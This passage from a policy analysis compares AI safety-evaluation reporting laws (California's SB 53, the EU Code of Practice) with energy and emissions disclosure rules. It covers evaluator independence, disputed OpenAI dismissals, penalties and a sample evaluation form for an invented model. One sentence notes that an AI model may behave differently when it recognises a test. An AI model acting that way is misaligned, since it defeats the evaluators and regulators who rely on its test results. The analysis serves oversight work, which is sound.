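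METR's estimate is consistent with both views. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. If progress doubled and AI caused 60% of the extra speed, AI alone would account for only a 1.6-fold rate. Whether that crosses the threshold depends on whether "plausibly due to AI" means all of the increase or most of it. Better measurement would narrow the range, but only Anthropic can clarify the wording, and Anthropic is also the company that has to act when it crosses the threshold.

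### Who controls the evaluator's access

METR could examine Anthropic because Anthropic allowed it to. An evaluator that depends on a company's permission has a reason to avoid offending that company, even if nobody mentions it. The right to disclose redactions gives METR some protection, because a company can't quietly turn a critical report into a favourable one, but the company can still choose not to invite METR back.

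Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about how safe it is for employees to do so. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack independently at OpenAI's request and published a detailed report in late August. At the start of October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact, and he and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the attack.

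OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". According to Chan (2026), in the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no specific reasons and did not link the dismissals to METR.

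The three researchers give a different account. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and said they feared OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

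Public information doesn't settle which account is right. An employee with a duty to talk to an auditor can still break a legitimate rule about what to send, but a company can also use such a rule as a pretext. Either way, OpenAI employees who are unsure what METR is allowed to see now have a strong reason to send less.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers who report to the authorities or a manager, but it may not protect an employee who gives the same information to an outside evaluator such as METR.

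## Which parts of energy disclosure carry over to safety reporting

Several authors have compared AI risk reporting with climate reporting, but they mostly mean reports by ordinary companies on the risks they face from AI. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) develops the comparison furthest. In their account, companies first reported emissions voluntarily and inconsistently, and researchers measured what they disclosed. A common framework followed, then governments made reporting compulsory and companies changed their behaviour. They place AI risk at the start of the same sequence. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) proposes adding AI risks to existing schemes such as the Carbon Disclosure Project, which collects environmental data from companies. Nobody seems to have proposed energy disclosure as a template for reporting dangerous capability evaluations.

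Saeri and colleagues searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies. They estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledge no AI risks. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic because they were not publicly traded.

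The case that compulsory reporting changes behaviour rests on Britain's 2013 emissions reporting rule. By then, the factories studied had spent eight years in a carbon market that published each site's verified emissions in tonnes. Safety reporting has no comparable verified measure, so making it compulsory may not have the same effect.

### The six questions side by side

| Question | Energy and emissions rules | Safety reporting rules | What could carry over |
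|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports? | Sites above a power limit, companies above a revenue limit, models above a compute limit | Developers of models above a compute limit, in some cases with a revenue limit too | A numerical threshold, if legislators revise it often |
| What quantity? | Megawatt-hours or tonnes | Scores and a written argument | Filing the inputs with the result, and naming missing data |
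| To whom? | Only officials in the EU; the public under SB 253 | Officials in the EU; both in California | A public summary with a fuller confidential file |
| Who checks? | Ranges from nobody to paid assurance | Outside evaluators in the EU, with exceptions; nobody routinely in California | Paid checking, but by different methods |
| What happens on default? | Ranges from no set penalty to 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation in California; 3% of turnover in the EU | A penalty that grows with the company |
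| How did companies respond? | Modest emissions cuts in some studies; many data centres never filed | More documents, and disputes over whether they were complete | Little evidence yet |

### The threshold, the unit and the quantity

A numerical threshold works as a first filter because a company can tell in advance whether the law covers it. But it becomes outdated faster in safety law, because developers keep getting more capability from the same compute, while a 500-kilowatt data centre will draw the same power in ten years. The experts who drafted the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed that it would bind only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and suggested raising the threshold or adding capability tests.

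Legislators should choose the unit of reporting before the metric. The EU's data centre database has exact metering rules, but it reports by building, so better meters would not reveal the energy used by a single training run. A safety law needs test results for each named version of a model, because versions can have different tools and safeguards, and a test of one may reveal little about another. It also needs regular reports on internal use, because reports tied to a release miss some of what developers do with models in-house. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that ongoing uses such as AI research may go unreported if they did not help to produce the released model.

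The EU required energy figures before it had settled how to measure them. That was sensible, because officials can correct an estimate later if the developer has filed the inputs. If the Commission decided to count 900 watts per chip instead of 700, anyone could multiply Meta's chip-hours by the new figure. Safety test scores can't be corrected this way, so if the testers gave up too early, someone has to run the test again on the same version of the model. An error also does more damage in a safety report, since a score that is too low may persuade a company to release a dangerous model.

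Early reporting can still work if the developer keeps the tested version and the transcripts, and explains what the score can prove. Keeping documents for ten years, as the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter* requires for energy figures, would not be enough. McCaslin and colleagues propose that each report state which scores would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and whether the testers set those thresholds before they ran the test.

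The rule on missing data carries over almost unchanged. On the EU energy form, a provider that cannot estimate its consumption must state what information it lacks. The Code has a similar rule for serious incidents. An evaluation report could list the tests that a developer did not run and explain why. Disclosing gaps matters more for safety, because an official can estimate a missing energy figure from chip-hours but cannot estimate the result of a test that never took place. If OpenAI had had to write "no tier assigned" for loss of control, it would have admitted this at the start of its dispute with the Midas Project.

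Safety reporting has no unit like the megawatt-hour, which means the same thing in every energy report. A score of 60% on one biology test may indicate more danger than 80% on another. An evaluation report also contains a judgement, such as whether a model could replace a scarce expert. A law can require reports to present the facts in a fixed format and the reasoning separately, so readers can accept the facts and still dispute the conclusion.

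### Public summary and confidential file

The case for secrecy in safety law is stronger than the data centre lobby's case was, because an evaluation result might help someone choose which model to ask about a weapon.

Confidential reports are also more useful for safety than for energy. Tomar found significant emissions cuts only after emissions data were published, but a regulator that learns privately that a model is dangerous can demand safeguards without publicity, if it has the power to do so and its staff read the reports.

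Saeri and colleagues argue that confidential reports must complement public ones, because only a public record lets outsiders compare companies and track them over time. They add that a company can acknowledge a risk without describing its defences. Under the Code, the AI Office receives the safety report with only the redactions that national security law requires, but the public may receive nothing. A reasonable public minimum would be the name of each test, the threshold set in advance, whether the model reached it and who checked. For biological weapons, even that could disclose too much, and the independent statement that McCaslin and colleagues propose could replace it.

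### Checks and penalties

Mandatory disclosures can be inaccurate when nobody funds checks, as happened with US food labels. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sampled products in 1994 and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later abandoned random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. The labels were unreliable even though vitamin content is a physical quantity that a laboratory can measure about as objectively as a meter measures electricity.

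Officials can easily check energy figures against bills and invoices. A safety evaluation leaves few such records outside the developer, so officials may have to repeat it to check the results.

Repeating tests requires experts, who are scarce. The Code's drafters want the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. If the safety duties bound 15 companies, the unit would have fewer than seven people per company to cover four kinds of risk and several releases a year. The drafters also urge the Commission to recruit faster and pay technical staff more, as the UK's AI Security Institute has done.

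Penalties for failing to report need to be larger in safety law than in energy law, because the company has more to gain. A company that skips an energy report saves some staff time and perhaps some embarrassment, while one that skips a safety test may be able to release its model sooner. Suppose a developer earns $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day, and expects a new model to raise its revenue by 5%. Each day of delay would cost it $5 million. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would equal the revenue lost in about five hours of delay, while the EU's 3% of turnover would equal 219 days' worth.

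The penalty should apply to missing or false reports, not to bad results, because otherwise developers will have a reason not to look for bad results. Excessive warnings are also a risk. Shen and colleagues note that more foods listed sesame after the United States made it a labelled allergen, because companies were less likely to be penalized for over-reporting. A developer could similarly declare every model possibly dangerous, and officials would learn nothing from it. The developer would have less reason to do this if the declaration also committed it to expensive safeguards, as it does under Anthropic's policy.

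### Effects and timing

Evaluation reports lack the common unit that let managers and investors compare companies' emissions. The reports are more likely to do good as warnings to people who can act, such as an official who demands a safeguard or a customer who delays a purchase, so they have to arrive in time.

The 22-month reporting delay possible under SB 253 does little harm to the climate, but a safety report delayed that long might describe a model that had already caused damage.

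Incident reports also come after the event. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that they do not prevent hazards, though they can limit further harm and expose weak controls. The Code gives companies two days to report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These deadlines are short by the standards of energy law, but they run only from when the company learns that its model was involved.

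Evaluation results therefore need to reach officials before release. The Code mostly achieves this, except when a company uses the 15-business-day grace period. The company must first send an interim report justifying the release, but that report need not include the test results. If the company publishes the model's weights, people could download copies for three weeks before the AI Office sees the results, and nobody could recall those copies.

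### A score, a forecast and a safety plan in court

In the United States, a safety law must also survive a free-speech challenge. The Ninth Circuit's climate ruling favoured facts about a company's own operations over predictions and policy judgements. FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit’s SB 261 Oral Argument* describes the judges at the January hearing looking for a similar distinction between standardised data and narrative that depends on judgement.

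A test score falls mostly on the safe side of that line. "The model answered 27 of 48 questions correctly" is a past fact about the developer's own product, and customers as well as investors may rely on it, so it is closer to an ordinary product disclosure than an emissions total is. The state would have a stronger case if it specified which details must accompany the score, because a company could otherwise argue that the number was misleading.

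A risk forecast is much more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. A required statement that a model has a 2% chance of contributing to a mass-casualty attack would resemble the speculative climate-risk reports that the court blocked. California could argue that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, but it would also have to show that no less restrictive method would work, and the developer would reply that the state could test the model itself. The EU does not face this constitutional problem, and its Code already requires companies to estimate when their models will reach a higher risk tier than any they have reached so far.

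A safety plan contains both facts, such as a list of the safeguards a company uses, and judgements, such as an explanation of why the remaining risk is acceptable. SB 53 lets developers choose much of the content of their plans, so they do not have to endorse an official view, which helps the state's case. A law that required developers to argue that their plans are adequate would be harder to uphold.

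Another case may clarify the legal position of test scores. A court refused xAI's request to block California's law on disclosing training data. On appeal, California has told the Ninth Circuit that the law serves "an important governmental interest", according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. A win for California would protect rules on test scores more than rules on forecasts, because training data and scores both concern what a developer has already done.

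### Three gaps in disclosure laws

Shen and colleagues identify three common fallacies in laws on training data, each of which leaves a gap between the law's aims and its results. Their analysis is an equally good test of energy and safety rules.

A specification gap exists when the required information cannot serve the law's purpose. An author who wants to know whether a developer used a particular book needs some way to search the training data, but California's training data law requires only a summary. SB 53 has a similar gap, because a summary of results does not let outsiders judge how hard the testers tried. The EU's energy form has this gap for inference, because providers report operations instead of electricity. The Code's safety chapter is better because it requires sample outputs, details of elicitation and comparisons with human performance.

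An enforcement gap arises when nobody makes companies do what the law requires. Shen and colleagues recommend one responsible agency with enough resources, and penalties in proportion to the violation. The AI Act provides the agency and the penalties, but the agency may not have enough staff. SB 53 divides the work between an emergency agency and the Attorney General. Shen and colleagues also advise against requiring claims that nobody can verify, unless the law creates a way to verify them. A bare statement that a model is safe would be unverifiable unless officials could examine the model.

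If companies file accurate reports and nothing changes, an impact gap remains. American home loans come with 50 disclosure forms, which overwhelm borrowers and do not stop predatory lending. Customers also cannot switch to a better product if every product has the same flaw. Shen and colleagues therefore propose writing disclosures for journalists, academics and non-profits who can interpret them, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's framework.

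To judge whether a safety law had closed the impact gap, it would be better to count how often a report led someone to delay, restrict or repair a model. The number of reports would not show whether the gap had closed. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of companies' annual reports, found that annual reports are useful for tracking what companies disclose about AI risk but may not be suitable for tracking actual incidents.

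### A draft evaluation form

The EU energy form has several features worth copying, including fixed units, a method beside each figure, a rule for missing data and a mark showing who may read each entry. The draft below combines them with parts of STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues. It uses an invented model, Heron 2, whose developer would file one page for each test.

| Field | Entry for Heron 2 | Reader | Can an inspector check it? |
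|---|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Build of 3 March, without refusal training; digital fingerprint attached | Regulator | Yes, against the stored model |
| Harm and user | A science graduate seeking a known biological weapon | Public | No, the choice is a judgement |
| Test | 48 questions on fixing failed laboratory work, all used | Public | Yes, from the test file |
| Level set in advance | Below 60% rules out expert-level help; filed on 1 February | Public | Yes, from the filing date |
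| Effort | One attempt per question, with web search | Public | Yes, from the logs |
| Result | 27 of 48 correct (56%) | Public | Yes, by marking the answers again |
| 95% range | 42% to 70% | Public | Yes, by calculation |
| Result with more effort | 36 of 48 (75%) correct at least once in five attempts | Regulator | Yes, from the logs |
| Human comparison | 20 science graduates averaged 60% | Public | Partly, from the study's records |
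| Outside check | An evaluator with six days' access got 28 of 48 on one attempt | Public | Yes, by asking the evaluator |
| Not tested | Help during real laboratory work; no time before release | Public | Partly; staff would have to confirm the reason |
| Conclusion | Expert-level help ruled out | Public | No, this is a judgement |

An inspector could check eight of the twelve entries from records or by simple calculation, and two more in part. Those checks would be enough for an inspector without a biology degree to challenge the conclusion. The model scored below 60% with one attempt, but 48 questions are too few to be confident that its true success rate is below 60%. With five attempts, its score rises to 75%. The outside evaluator's result offers little reassurance because that test also allowed only one attempt.

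The Code requires testers to match the abilities of likely misusers, who can ask a question five times. This answers the developer's possible objection that five attempts are unrealistic. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) also notes that Anthropic reported five-attempt results for some weapons-related tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The form's weakest point is the choice of test. If the 48 questions miss the hardest step in making a weapon, the form would mislead even if every figure on it were accurate. Energy reports have a similar weakness when developers choose what counts as part of a training run, but a regulator can fix that by defining the term. For evaluations, the regulator could name a few compulsory tests, but would have to replace them as they became too easy for newer models.

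### Disclosure first, or audits, testing and licences

Saeri and colleagues favour disclosure because comparable reports would give investors and regulators a record they can use. They propose that every large company report on a few common risks, plus others that depend on its industry and its role in AI, and they compare this with the GHG Protocol's three scopes. McCaslin and colleagues add that thorough evaluation reports help governments avoid being too cautious or not cautious enough. Disclosure rules are also fairly easy to revise, which is useful while testing methods keep changing.

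The climate precedent was slow, however. An international task force published recommendations on climate reporting in 2017, and international standards incorporated them in 2023. At METR's latest estimate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the length of the tasks AI can complete would double 20 times in six years. The trend may well end sooner, but even a few doublings could leave legislators with rules written for much weaker models.

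The American emissions programme is another warning for those who want to start with disclosure, because the carbon price expected to follow it was never introduced.

*Certified Safe* (2024) describes a stricter alternative called approval regulation, in which a developer needs a regulator's permission to proceed, as in the MONITOR Act. Companies would have strong incentives to cheat, and these would grow as AI becomes more valuable. Volkswagen, for example, equipped 11 million vehicles with software that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests, which came to light after an employee defied instructions and told regulators. An AI model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, even if its engineers are honest.

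Auditors with access to logs and staff are more likely to detect that. A law could give them a right of access and let the regulator appoint them, so they would not depend on the company's invitation. The Code's drafters also want a dedicated whistleblower channel at the AI Office, which would help under any of these systems.

Government testing before release does not rely on the developer's own effort, but it comes too late for risks from models the developer already uses internally.

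Licensing and auditing require much of the same information as a disclosure law. An agency that licenses a model has to know which version it is approving, how hard the testers tried and what they left out. An auditor needs a written claim to check. The disagreement is mostly about what happens while a report is incomplete. With disclosure alone, the developer can release the model and the state may object later, whereas under a licensing law the developer has to wait.
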